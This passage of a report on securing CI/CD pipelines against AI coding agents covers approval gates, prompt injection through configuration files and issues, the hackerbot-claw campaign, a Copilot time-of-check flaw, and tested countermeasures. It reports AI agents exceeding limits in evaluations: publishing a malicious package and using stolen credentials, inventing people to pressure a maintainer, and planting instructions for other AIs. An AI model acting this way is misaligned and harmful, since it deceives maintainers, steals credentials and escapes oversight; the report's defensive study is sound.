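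Readers cannot tell from the report how common this is. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic gave neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts it reviewed. Anthropic was also the only investigator.

An earlier disclosure comes much closer to second-order execution. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which its Mythos 5 model had to break into a fictional company and retrieve hidden data. The model published a harmful package on the Python Package Index, expecting the fictional company's systems to install it. Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected, and the package was public for about an hour.

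The package ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs new Python packages to check them for malware. The package's code took credentials from the scanner, and the model used them to reach more of the company's infrastructure. All three conditions held: the scanner would install the package anyway, the model had written the package's contents, and the scanner had credentials that the model lacked. The model had not chosen this company as a target or known that it existed.

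The exercise had instructed the model to attack, so this isn't a case of an agent overstepping during routine work. The model considered early on that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet was real, but then convinced itself it was in a simulation. In a later analysis, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when Anthropic made it clearer in the transcript that the situation was not a simulation. Anthropic nevertheless considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to conduct a cyberattack.

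The same model later tried to get code into a project through a pull request. This happened during cybersecurity exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Internet access was enabled, and the developers' filters against misuse were switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those ten runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5.

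In the most serious case, the agent proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people to press a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. The agent also planted instructions where it reasoned that other AI systems might find and follow them. If another agent followed them, that would be second-order execution. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

AISI had not told the agent to deceive anyone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended limits, but it also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. The unsanctioned activity took place between July 25 and July 28, when AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving its systems. Nightly scripts also run with nobody watching, but they normally repeat what they did the night before, while an agent can spend those hours finding a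 new way to reach its goal.

### An outsider that tries again

An agent can also be the stranger who sets off somebody else's pipeline. The hackerbot-claw account appeared on GitHub on February 20, 2026, and spent the next ten days looking for workflows it could exploit. It opened pull requests and posted comments to start them. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, traced seven targets for StepSecurity:

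| Target | What the account controlled | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| awesome-go, a popular list of software for the Go language | A script in the pull request | Its code ran and took a job token with write access |
| Akri, a project for Kubernetes | A script in the pull request | Its code ran |
| Trivy, Aqua Security's vulnerability scanner | A build step in the pull request | Its code ran and took a personal access token |
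| Datadog's infrastructure scanner | A file name | Its code ran and pushed a harmless commit |
| A Microsoft project for AI agents | A branch name | Its code probably ran |
| RustPython, a version of the Python language | A branch name | The shell processed part of the name, then hit an error |
| Ambient Code's platform | A configuration file for a reviewing agent | The agent refused |

Sharma's article gives the number of successes as "at least 4", 5 and "at least 6" in different places, and InfoQ (2026) reports five. Most of the disagreement is over whether to count Microsoft and RustPython. Code definitely ran at the first four targets in the table. At Microsoft, the evidence that code ran is that a step which should take milliseconds lasted more than two and a half minutes. The attack on RustPython only partly executed.

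Trivy suffered the worst damage. Nineteen minutes after the run, someone used the stolen personal token to push a commit directly to the repository. A job token would have expired when the job ended. According to Aqua Security's disclosure, which Sharma summarises, the intruder also made the repository private, deleted years of releases and uploaded a suspicious extension to the Open VSX marketplace.

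None of the techniques was new, which again supports the sceptic's view, but the account's handling of failure stands out. At awesome-go, it opened six pull requests over 18 hours. The first four failed for technical reasons and the last two worked. At Datadog, the injected command failed in one pull request and succeeded in another 18 minutes later. At RustPython, one pull request didn't reach the vulnerable step, but another, opened within nine minutes of it, did.

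A conventional scanner can try a long list of prepared attacks, but a person usually has to work out why one failed in a particular workflow. An agent may be able to do this itself, as Wiz's tool did at Snowflake. Public run logs help because an outsider can read them to see what went wrong. Accidental obstacles, such as an unusual build setup, might once have protected a careless project, but they are less useful when correcting the attack takes almost no effort.

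It is less certain that an agent was doing this work. The account called itself an "autonomous security research agent powered by claude-opus-4-5", and Sharma accepts that description. Hamsen and colleagues also call it an AI agent, and conclude that autonomous agents can systematically probe CI/CD systems. Both sources rely largely on the account's self-description and visible activity. In its *hackerbot-claw Operation Review*, Upwind calls the campaign fully autonomous but thinks a penetration tester, someone who tests defences by attacking them, was probably behind it. Both can be true if a person built the tool and let it run, but outsiders can't see how much that person did afterwards.

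The campaign is better evidence that these workflows were exposed than that an AI agent can exploit them without help. Hamsen and colleagues counted 16 pull requests, two issues and eight comments between February 27 and March 2, few enough for one determined person to have made by hand. The account's profile described an index of 47 patterns of weakness, which ordinary software can search for. The persistent retries are consistent with an agent, but also with a person debugging failed attacks.

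### When the agent refuses

At two targets, the account tried to steer agents that the projects were using. At Ambient Code, it replaced the project's CLAUDE.md file, which the reviewing agent loaded as guidance from the owners. The agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, recognised the replacement as an attack, warned the maintainers and continued with an honest review. The agent did the same when the account tried a subtler version.

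In the *GitInject* tests, Sonnet 4.5 had followed planted instructions in the same kind of file. Sonnet 4.6 may be better at spotting them, or these particular instructions may have been clumsy, but two attempts are too few to tell.

Claude also ignored instructions planted in two issues in Datadog's main agent repository. Whoever wrote the issues knew some of the warnings in the workflow's prompt and included text to override those warnings. An agent's ability to read plain language sometimes helps the defender as well, because an agent can decline a command that looks suspicious and a shell can't.

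The other controls deserve more credit than Sharma gives them in calling Claude's detection "the only defense that held". Ambient Code had limited the agent to a few commands for reading and commenting, so it couldn't have changed the repository even if it had followed the planted text. Datadog's infrastructure scanner had no agent to block the account's code, which did run, but organisation-wide rules kept it from changing the main branch or the release tags, and Datadog found that no critical secrets were at risk. These restrictions would have worked equally well against a person, a script or an agent.

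### More changes than people can read

Agents can produce changes faster than people can review them, which makes it harder for tired reviewers to notice a dangerous one. Datadog already receives nearly 10,000 pull requests a week from inside and outside the company. Hamsen and colleagues don't say how many come from agents, so the figure doesn't show how much agents have added to the reviewers' work.

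Companies can use models to help review code changes. Datadog uses one to check every pull request for malicious changes. Claude's review of the subtler attack at Ambient Code took 89 seconds and cost $0.39, much less than paying an engineer to do it. A model that checks every change may also catch things that a hurried person would miss, although an attacker can try to manipulate the model too.

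But reviewing a change doesn't delay the pipeline run that the change starts. In the attack on Datadog's infrastructure scanner, the pipeline executed the planted command 17 seconds after the first pull request opened, and the alert from Datadog's reviewing model arrived 16 seconds after that. The command happened to fail. The attacking account then opened a new pull request, and its code pushed a commit to the repository within two and a quarter minutes. It could do so because the workflow had started without waiting for anyone's approval.

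## Human approval before a run

An approval gate requires a person to agree before a run or a release goes ahead. A gate in front of Datadog's workflow would have held the planted command until somebody had looked at the pull request. That person might still have approved it, since a gate can't ensure that the reviewer makes a good decision.

### Starting, merging and releasing

GitHub has separate gates for starting a run, merging a change and releasing software:

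| What the gate holds back | Who can approve | What has usually happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| A run on proposed code | Anyone with write access to the repository | The pipeline has not yet executed the code |
| A merge into a protected branch | As many reviewers as the owners require | The tests have already executed the code |
| A job that releases to a protected environment | Any one of up to six people or teams that the owners name | Earlier runs have built and tested the code |

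Approval to start a run began as a measure against abuse. When GitHub (2021) introduced it for first-time contributors, it also changed how it punished abusive runs, because maintainers risked losing their accounts over runs that strangers had started. If nobody approves a waiting run within 30 days, GitHub deletes it. Since July 28, 2026, GitHub has also held any run in a public repository that it suspects is malicious. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026) reports that someone with write access must approve such a run in a logged-in browser session. This requirement should keep an agent with only an access token from approving its own run.

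Merge approval, the most familiar gate, does little to stop second-order execution in tests. Teams run tests before the merge to show reviewers the results, so an agent's code has usually run by the time anyone approves it. Unread code can therefore run with a database password, however many approvals the merge requires. Merge approval does protect later runs, such as a nightly release from the main branch. For Copilot's pull requests, GitHub doesn't count the approval of the person who asked for the work, so a second person has to approve.

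According to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, a job can't read the secrets stored in a protected environment until a reviewer approves the job. This protects valuable secrets even if an agent has added a harmful workflow to a branch, provided that those secrets are stored only in that environment. By default, the person who started a release can also approve it if they are on the list of reviewers, and administrators can bypass the approval requirement, but the owners can change both settings.

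### What the approver sees

Before approving a run, a maintainer can read the proposed changes, but these don't show which secrets the run will receive, what a new library does when the workflow installs it, or what an earlier run left in the cache. In the date fix at the start, the approver would have seen a corrected function and a new test. They would have missed the most important fact, that the test would run with a database password, because it was in a file the agent hadn't touched.

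*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that the information needed to judge an agent's action "may not be located in the action". Someone who approves an agent's request to push a branch sees the push, but not the workflows it will start or the credentials those workflows hold.

Prompts on a developer's own machine have the same weakness. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that uninformative approval prompts contributed to 31 of them. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but whoever approves it also approves everything inside the script.

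### The Copilot flaw of 2025

GitHub released its Copilot coding agent as a public preview on May 19, 2025. The agent pushed to branches inside the repository, where runs can be privileged, and it could edit workflow files. Because of this risk, GitHub required a person with write access to approve every run that Copilot triggered. Two days after the release, adnanthekhan reported a way for an outsider to get a privileged run without approval.

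The approval requirement depended on who triggered the run, not on who wrote the workflow. If Copilot added a new workflow to its branch and someone else triggered it, the run needed no approval. A stranger could trigger it by opening a pull request against Copilot's branch, because GitHub at that time ran `pull_request_target` workflows from the pull request's target branch.

The stranger also had to get Copilot to write a harmful workflow. Copilot started work only after a maintainer had assigned it an issue, presumably after reading it. But Copilot read the issue a few seconds after the assignment, and the issue's author could change the text in between. The author could then restore the original text and delete the record of the edit, so a maintainer who checked later would find an ordinary feature request.

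Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, in which a system checks one thing and then uses another. adnanthekhan distinguishes instructions that most people wouldn't notice from instructions that nobody could have noticed. A careful maintainer might have spotted suspicious text hidden in a link, but couldn't have spotted text added after they read the issue.

The resulting run could have exposed all the secrets available to the repository and a job token with full write access. adnanthekhan demonstrated the flaw but doesn't report an attack on a real project. François Proulx of the security company BoostSecurity found it independently soon afterwards. BoostSecurity's *Split-Second Side Doors* puts the gap between assignment and reading at about three seconds.

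| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 21 | adnanthekhan reported the flaw to GitHub |
| May 22 | adnanthekhan reported a further route |
| May 22 or 23 | GitHub stopped pull requests against Copilot's branches from starting `pull_request_target` workflows |
| June 3 | BoostSecurity reported the flaw, and GitHub classed the report as a duplicate the next day |
| July | GitHub fixed the problem of issues changing between assignment and reading |
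| July 31 | GitHub paid a reward for adnanthekhan's first report |
| December 2 | adnanthekhan found that a second reported flaw still worked |

The exact date of the May fix is uncertain because adnanthekhan's post gives one date in its text and another in its timeline. The unanswered questions about the second flaw are more serious. adnanthekhan says only that it concerns the same general behaviour and has promised details once GitHub fixes it. In October GitHub said it would check with its engineers, and no later outcome appears to be public.

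After these fixes, someone's text could still lead Copilot to write a harmful workflow, but an outsider could no longer start that workflow directly. The approval button was then the main safeguard. adnanthekhan also complains that GitHub didn't offer the same blanket hold on runs for other companies' agents, so a team that switched from Copilot to a competitor's agent could lose the hold without noticing.

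### Approving one version and running another

The same gap exists wherever someone approves a change by name and the automation fetches it later. Projects often require such approval because their full tests need secrets. A maintainer reads a stranger's pull request and starts a privileged run by commenting or, as adnanthekhan notes, with the manual trigger. If the run fetches the latest version of the pull request, it may include changes the maintainer has never seen.

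NVIDIA had a bot that copied an outside contributor's code to a branch inside the repository when a maintainer commented that the pull request was ready for testing. BoostSecurity found in April 2025 that the contributor could replace the code between the comment and the copy. The project already required approval for all outside contributors, which NVIDIA and BoostSecurity had considered enough to address an earlier finding. But the bot put its copy on a trusted branch, and the copy could include new workflow files. NVIDIA changed the bot so that the maintainer's comment had to identify the exact commit to test.

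Jupyter Notebook, a widely used Python project, tried to close this gap in 2024 by comparing the time of the last push with the time of the maintainer's comment. The script looked for the push time in the wrong place, found nothing, skipped the check and continued. The researcher who reported the original problem had approved the fix, and BoostSecurity heard that people at GitHub's Security Lab had too. The project disabled the workflow in November 2025.

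Merge approvals have a similar weakness. In *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved*, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) warns that a developer can change the code after a reviewer has approved it, unless the repository is set to cancel approvals when new commits arrive.

BoostSecurity recommends tying every approval to a specific commit. A formal review on GitHub already records the commit the reviewer was looking at, while an ordinary comment doesn't. This is a sound fix for changes to the repository's own files, but it doesn't cover what the run fetches from elsewhere. On the day of the tj-actions attack, a maintainer could have approved an exact commit and the run would still have downloaded the altered action, because the commit referred to it by a tag that the attacker had moved.

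### Letting owners skip approval

On March 13, 2026, GitHub added a setting that lets administrators skip approval for Copilot's runs. GitHub said that waiting for approval slowed feedback from tests. An agent that needs five attempts to repair a failing test needs five approvals, and if the maintainer is asleep, it has to wait until morning for the first one.

GitHub's settings page warns that turning approval off could let Copilot's unreviewed code change the repository or read its secrets. An administrator who turns it off is relying on whoever assigns the task to judge in advance what Copilot will write. adnanthekhan had predicted that tired developers would automate these approvals, perhaps with a cursory check by a language model, leaving the initial prompt as the only thing a person reviewed. With the new setting, administrators can remove the approval step without any such automation.

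In July 2026 GitHub introduced a different kind of approval, for agents that label, assign or close issues. An agent can suggest such a change, which waits in a panel until someone accepts it. The agent can also rate its confidence in the change, and GitHub applies high-confidence changes without waiting for approval. GitHub calls these approvals "a workflow convenience, not a security control", because an agent with permission to edit issues can skip the suggestion and make the change directly.

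That statement is about edits to issues, not workflow runs. When a run needs approval, GitHub's servers hold it whether or not the agent cooperates. In June, GitHub's *actions Archives* described approval for runs on bots' pull requests as "a security measure". But adding a label to an issue can start a workflow, so an owner who wants to keep an agent from starting that workflow shouldn't rely on the suggestion panel.

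### How carefully people review

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading requests closely after approving many harmless ones. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. The best measurements, from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), cover the prompts Claude Code shows before it runs a command on a developer's machine.

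Users approved 97% of those prompts. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore also commissioned an experiment, in which a research company had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent. Partway through each session, the company replaced one prompt with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

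Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which an automated classifier decides whether each command may run. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and testers working in an artificial project may have cared less than they would about their own. Still, even early in a session the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands, and developers would have to do far better on their own projects for these prompts to look like a dependable safeguard.

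Approving a pipeline run comes up less often than approving a single command, and the approver can read a whole set of changes at once. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented, which suggests that people pay more attention to larger decisions. But users may reject a plan because they dislike the design, so the figure is weak evidence that they would notice a security problem. No published study seems to measure how often maintainers refuse an agent's pipeline run, or how often they should.

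There is more evidence about merges. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Other AI agents were the only reviewers for a further 23%, so about 16% had a recorded review by a person. The share that people read may be higher, because a maintainer can read a change and merge it without leaving a review.

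In repositories that had pull requests from both agents and people, a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the people's. The low overall rate of human review may therefore have more to do with the repositories than with the agents. However, about a quarter of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix something, compared with under 2% of comments on people's pull requests.

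AI-written code may take more work to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. A team that puts this extra work into every change will have less time for the dangerous ones.

### More requests, less safety

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a simulation of this trade-off. An automated guard sends some of an agent's actions to a person and lets the rest through. The person judges perfectly up to a certain number of requests, the capacity, and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a floor of 20%. With ℓ for the number of requests so far and C for the capacity, reliability is:

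r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 is therefore right every time at the 25th request, half the time at the 50th and one time in five from the 65th onwards. Turan applied this to 125 actions, most of them deliberately difficult to judge:

| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions sent to the reviewer at the safest setting | Dangerous actions that got through at that setting | Dangerous actions that got through when the reviewer saw everything |
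|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every case, asking about every action was worse than asking about roughly two-thirds of them. Turan assumed that people tire, so the simulation was bound to produce some effect of this kind, and the exact rate of tiring is invented. The simulation still shows that a guard can do harm by asking too often, even if each request seems prudent on its own.

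An attacker could exploit the same fatigue. In the simulation, an attacker hid one malicious action among 50 harmless ones. When the guard sent 88% of the harmless actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, the malicious one got through 40% of the time. When it sent only 26%, the reviewer was still fresh and caught it. A pipeline that asks for approval after each of an agent's pushes could tire its maintainers in the same way, even without an attacker.

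### What a gate is worth

*GitInject* gives the strongest case for approval. Every attack in the study fails if a maintainer withholds approval, including the one that only runs up a bill, because the agent never starts. An approved run is still as vulnerable as before, since approval doesn't restrict the agent or sanitize what it reads. The researchers didn't measure approval as a defence. They treat it as a different kind of service, because a project that approves each run no longer has fully automated review.

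The approval gate's usefulness depends on how well the maintainer judges which runs to refuse. A quick look may be enough to catch an obvious attack, such as a stranger's pull request that replaces the build script with something unreadable, but even a long look may miss a hidden fault in a library update. A maintainer who refuses every doubtful run will soon have a queue of waiting runs and a reason to turn the gate off.

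Some teams watch agents as they work instead of approving their actions first. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users let agents act without approval more often but also interrupt them more often. This can work when someone is watching the agent in an editor, but it is much less useful for a pipeline, which may execute the code and finish before anybody opens the log.

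Other systems let a model approve changes. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes a preview feature, off by default, that counts Copilot's approval towards the number a repository requires. If a repository requires only one approval, a change could reach the main branch without a person approving it. GitHub cancels Copilot's approval if new commits arrive. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* lets owners write a policy that specifies where Claude may approve and how many people must approve changes to particular files. The check reads the policy from the default branch, so editing the policy in a pull request doesn't loosen the rules for that pull request.

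A model doesn't get tired, and in Anthropic's experiment it recognised dangerous commands far better than people did. But it can read the same planted text as the agent it is checking, and such text misled several reviewing agents in the *GitInject* tests. Letting a model approve changes to documentation but requiring a person to approve changes to build scripts seems a sensible compromise, although an agent can still put harmful code in an ordinary test.

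Owners can also save people's attention for the decisions where it matters most. While making auto mode the default, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. People are more likely to properly review a release that needs approval twice a month than a test run that needs it forty times a day. But the approver can judge only what they are shown, and a poisoned cache like the one at Ultralytics would give them no reason to refuse the release.

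## Limiting what a triggered run can do

An approval gate depends on the approver paying attention. Other safeguards limit a run without human review by removing one of the three conditions an agent needs to gain something from it: the run happens, the agent can influence what the run executes, and the run has privileges the agent lacks.

Removing one condition is enough for that run, but the pipeline's purpose usually limits which one the owner can remove. A test pipeline exists to execute new code, so the owner has to take away its privileges rather than the agent's influence. A release pipeline needs the right to publish, so the owner has to control what goes into it.

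### Fewer runs

The simplest way to stop an agent from starting a run is to write a condition into the workflow file. This is weak when the run takes that file from the agent's own branch, because an agent that can edit workflows can delete the condition. Rules that GitHub enforces outside the repository's files don't have this problem. With the rules described in a March roadmap (GitHub, 2026), an organisation could, for example, let only maintainers start workflows by hand, so that a contributor with write access can't set off a release. It could also forbid `pull_request_target` in all its repositories. The rules have an evaluate mode, which reports the runs they would have blocked but lets them proceed.

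GitHub used the same mechanism for its default block on `pull_request_target` in public repositories. It first scheduled enforcement for November 2, 2026, then moved it to December 2, with the rule in evaluate mode until then. Owners could use the extra month to find workflows that depend on the trigger.

Agents inside pipelines need a check on who can start them, preferably one that is on by default. Wang and colleagues counted far more workflows protected by checks built into the packaged actions than by checks that workflow authors had added, although authors had less reason to add a check if the action already had one.

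### Less influence

GitHub takes the workflow file for `pull_request_target` from the default branch. A reviewing agent should likewise read its configuration files, including the project's standing instructions, from that branch and treat any version in the pull request as material to review.

This is hard because the agent's maker decides which files count as instructions. *GitInject* recommends excluding every such file when it comes from an untrusted branch, but also reports that the list grew during the study. It began with Markdown files such as CLAUDE.md and later included command files in another format and custom tools written in Python and TypeScript. The researchers didn't test whether the newer kinds could be used in an attack, but an owner who blocks only the files known today may miss one that the next release adds.

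Unlike a script, a language model can't treat outside text purely as data. GitHub's product for agentic workflows cleans the text before the agent reads it. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, this step converts HTML tags into plain text, removes links to unapproved sites, disables mentions of other users and cuts off very long input. These measures stop some tricks, but they don't filter out planted instructions written in ordinary English.

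Withholding the text from the agent is more reliable. The filter that ranks material by its author now defaults to "approved" in public repositories, so the agent doesn't see issues from strangers unless the owner lowers the setting.

Outsiders can also influence a run through caches and third-party actions. GitHub's read-only rule addresses much of the cache problem. For actions, GitHub's roadmap proposes a lock file that records the exact commit of every action a workflow uses, including actions called by other actions. If an action didn't match its recorded commit, the workflow would stop before any job started. In the tj-actions attack, this could have protected projects that had recorded the genuine version from the moved tag. GitHub aimed to release a public preview within three to six months.

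### A smaller privilege gap

In the date-fix example at the start of this report, the test ran with a database password and a token that could write to the repository, but it needed neither. The owner could give the branch's tests a read-only token and no secrets, and run the database tests only after someone has reviewed and merged the change.

This treats the agent's branch like a stranger's fork. Bugs in the database code may therefore not be found until after the merge. A throwaway database with invented records avoids much of that problem, because its password would be of very little use to a thief and can be given to the run more safely.

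Environments help enforce the division. If the owner stores the real password in an environment that only the main branch may use, a run on an agent's branch can't read it, even if the agent has added a new workflow that requests it. Runs started by `pull_request_target` can still read it, since they execute on the default branch.

The roadmap goes further with secrets that GitHub would release only to a particular workflow, branch or environment, and would withhold if someone had modified the workflow. GitHub also planned that write access to a repository would no longer include the right to manage its secrets. An agent that pushes code has no evident need for that right, which would let it replace a publishing key, for example.

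Cline had a forgotten publishing token that an attacker could steal. Short-lived credentials avoid this problem, but a poisoned release run can use its credential immediately, so the release pipeline still needs protection from outside influence.

Network restrictions can also limit where a run sends its secrets. GitHub's own runners have had unrestricted internet access. The roadmap describes a firewall that would run outside the runner's virtual machine, so even code with full control of the machine couldn't switch it off. Owners would list the addresses a run may reach. This would block a direct transfer to an attacker's server, but not the method used against tj-actions users, whose pipelines printed their credentials into logs on GitHub itself.

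### GitInject's tests of countermeasures

*GitInject* tested several of these measures on fully automated code review. The tests used nine of the paper's attacks, leaving out the two that arrive through issues, and five legitimate review tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or spotting documentation that no longer matches the code. Each attack and task ran five times under each defence.

| Defence | Legitimate tasks that worked, of 5 | Attacks that succeeded, of 9 | What still worked for the attacker |
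|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 | Everything |
| Not saving the job token with the downloaded code | 5 | 6 | Four manipulated reviews, theft of the Gemini key, running up a bill |
| Limiting the agent's tools | 4 | 5 | Four manipulated reviews, running up a bill |
| Removing .md files before the agent starts | 4 | 3 | Token theft and a manipulated review through the pull request's text, running up a bill |
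| The three measures above together | 4 | 2 | A manipulated review through the pull request's text, running up a bill |
| Reviewing only listed authors' pull requests | 4 | 0 | Nothing in this set |
| All four measures | 3 | 0 | Nothing in this set |

The first measure is a one-line setting on the checkout step, `persist-credentials: false`. It stops three attacks and has no downside on these tasks. The researchers recommend it for every repository that uses the step, with or without an agent. It doesn't protect the Gemini key, which is in the agent program's memory, not in the downloaded files.

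Limiting the agent's tools blocked every credential theft in the set, because each one needed a shell command. It didn't stop the manipulated reviews, in which a false claim persuades the agent to leave out a security weakness, because those attacks involve no tool call to block. A program can detect a forbidden command more easily than it can detect something missing from a review.

Removing the .md files stopped the three manipulated reviews that relied on a configuration file, but it also kept the agent from reading the project's documentation. Neither this nor the tool limit stopped the attack that runs up a bill, because the model has to read a long pull request before it can act on it.

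The table also shows overlap between the measures that the researchers don't discuss. Not saving the token and removing the .md files would together leave the same two attacks working as all three simple measures do, so the tool limit stops no additional attacks in this set. It is still worth having because a real attacker isn't restricted to these nine attacks.

The author filter was certain to stop all nine attacks in this test because they arrived in pull requests from people who weren't on the trusted list, and the filter refuses to review such pull requests. It would not stop a harmful configuration file that someone had merged earlier. If the owner had put a coding agent on the list, the filter would also accept a pull request in which that agent had followed a stranger's instructions. And if a project set up automated review to handle outside contributions, the filter would deny that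 review to contributors who aren't on the list.

The scores come from only five tasks and nine attacks, so they indicate what each measure can affect but can't be read as success rates. The researchers recommend the three cheap measures as a baseline for projects that accept outside contributions. With those in place, there is still one way to produce a misleading review, and the owner's bill has no upper limit.

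Another test used a reviewer agent that could advise but not merge. Four of the five tasks still worked, but all nine attacks still succeeded. The agent could no longer merge a bad change by itself, but it could still tell a maintainer that the change was fine.

### Separating proposals from actions

GitHub's product for agentic workflows, which entered public preview on June 11, 2026 (GitHub, 2026), takes the division between advising and acting much further. The design, which GitHub described in March, is based on the assumption that "an agent will try to read and write state that it shouldn't". The agent therefore has no permission to change anything. It submits requests, which other jobs carry out or reject.

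Take the stranger from earlier who reported that a photo-editing program crashes. If the owner has lowered the author filter so that the agent can see the report, the workflow goes through these stages:

1. A first job checks whether the person who started the workflow has a permitted role. If not, everything else is skipped.
2. A second job cleans the text of the report.
3. The agent starts in a container, an isolated environment on the runner, with read-only permissions. It searches the code, looks for duplicate reports and decides to add the label "bug" and post a reply. Calling its tools for these actions only adds two requests to a file.
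4. After the agent has finished, the workflow removes any known secrets from its files and saves the requests as an artifact.
5. A separate job asks a model to look for leaked secrets, malicious code and breaches of policy in the requests. This job can't write to the repository. If it finds a threat, the workflow ends and nothing changes on GitHub.
6. The remaining requests go to jobs with write permission, which check them against the owner's list, clean the text again, then add the label and post the reply.

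A firewall also limits which sites the agent can contact, and the agent works without the usual credentials. A proxy outside the container adds the model key to each request, and a gateway does the same for the credentials that the agent's other tools need. An agent that follows a planted instruction to search its environment for keys should therefore find none. But GitHub warns that the proxy can't distinguish the agent from other code in the same container. Such code might not be able to steal the model key, but it could perhaps still make requests that the owner pays for.

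The list of allowed actions in the last stage limits the agent's authority. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, the owner declares which kinds of action the agent may request, and most kinds have a cap, such as one comment or one new issue per run. If the owner declares nothing, the agent can create a single issue, with a fixed label and title prefix. In GitHub's *Example* of automated repository maintenance, an agent reads issues from people nobody has approved, and the runtime rejects any request for an action that isn't on the list.

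Code goes through the same process. GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* explains that the workflow exports the agent's commits as a patch, a file that records the changes line by line. A job with write permission applies the patch to a new branch and opens a pull request, by default as a draft. The job refuses patches that change certain protected files, including workflow files, lists of libraries and the agent's own instruction files. An owner can also restrict the agent's changes to specific files.

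The job that carries out the requests is still a deputy, since it uses its own privileges on behalf of an agent that has none. Unlike Hardy's compiler, it has a list of which of those privileges the agent may use. The agent in the example cannot push to the main branch, because none of the requests it can make would do that.

The list works only if the owner doesn't bypass it. GitHub says owners can still give a workflow direct write permissions or add jobs of their own, and describes these as separate trust boundaries. Whoever adds such a job has to check what it does with the agent's text.

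### What a permitted request can still do

The final jobs check what kind of action the agent has requested, but they have no general way to tell whether the action is a good idea. An agent misled by a stranger can still post false advice, apply the wrong label or close a valid issue, if the owner allows those actions. In GitLost, a comment was enough to publish a private file.

Reviews are a particular risk because an agent allowed to submit them can approve a pull request as well as comment on it, unless the owner restricts its reviews. GitHub recommends allowing only comments. A misleading comment can still influence a maintainer, but it doesn't count towards the approvals that a merge requires.

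The model that screens the requests might detect some of this. By default, though, it is the same model that powers the agent, with different instructions. Its input includes the original prompt and the agent's patch, so text that misled the agent may reach it too. GitHub also lets owners add conventional scanners at this stage, which don't follow instructions written in English.

Some of the permitted actions start further automation:

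| Action the owner can allow | What it can lead to |
|---|---|
| Start another workflow | A run with that workflow's privileges, using values the agent supplies |
| Approve a waiting run | Execution of code that GitHub was holding for a person |
| Merge a pull request | Every run that uses the main branch |
| Assign an issue to Copilot | A second agent that can write code |
| Push to a pull request's branch | Later tests of the agent's code |

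None of these is available unless the owner adds it, and GitHub applies further checks to several. For example, the owner has to name the workflows that the agent may start. If the agent asks for a particular branch, it must be the default branch unless the owner allows others. If neither the agent nor the owner names a branch, the workflow can run on the branch of the pull request that the agent is working on. But each addition raises the upper bound on the agent's authority. If an agent can start the release workflow, the bound includes everything that workflow can do, even though the agent's token is read-only. Letting an agent approve waiting runs defeats the purpose of the approval step, which was to involve a person.

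Ordinary code remains the most common way for a permitted request to have wider effects. The protected files don't include most source code or tests, and protecting those too would make the agent useless. If the agent opens a pull request with a harmful test, the separation has worked as GitHub intended, but a pipeline can still run the test.

The test pipeline doesn't start straight away by default, because the job that opens the pull request uses a job token. Many owners will want it to, and GitHub's *Triggering CI* tells them to create a personal access token with write access to the repository's contents and add it to the workflow. The agent can't read this token, but once it is added, the agent's code runs as soon as the pull request opens, with whatever privileges the test pipeline has. Before adding the token, an owner should make sure that the tests have no access to valuable secrets.

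Owners who want a person to review an agent's requests can attach a protected environment to the jobs that carry them out. The reviewer approves or rejects the requests after the agent has finished making them. Owners can also use a preview mode, in which the workflow shows what it would have done but changes nothing.

### Checking workflow files

Many of the mistakes in earlier cases were visible in the workflow file, so a program can look for them before an attacker does. GitHub's documentation for agentic workflows lists three such checkers. Actionlint finds errors in the file and the scripts it contains, zizmor looks for security flaws such as ways to gain extra privileges, and poutine focuses on risks from third-party actions. An owner has to request these checks when converting the plain-language instructions into a workflow, but the conversion always replaces movable version tags with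 exact commits. GitHub's own code scanner, CodeQL, also covers workflows and is free for public repositories.

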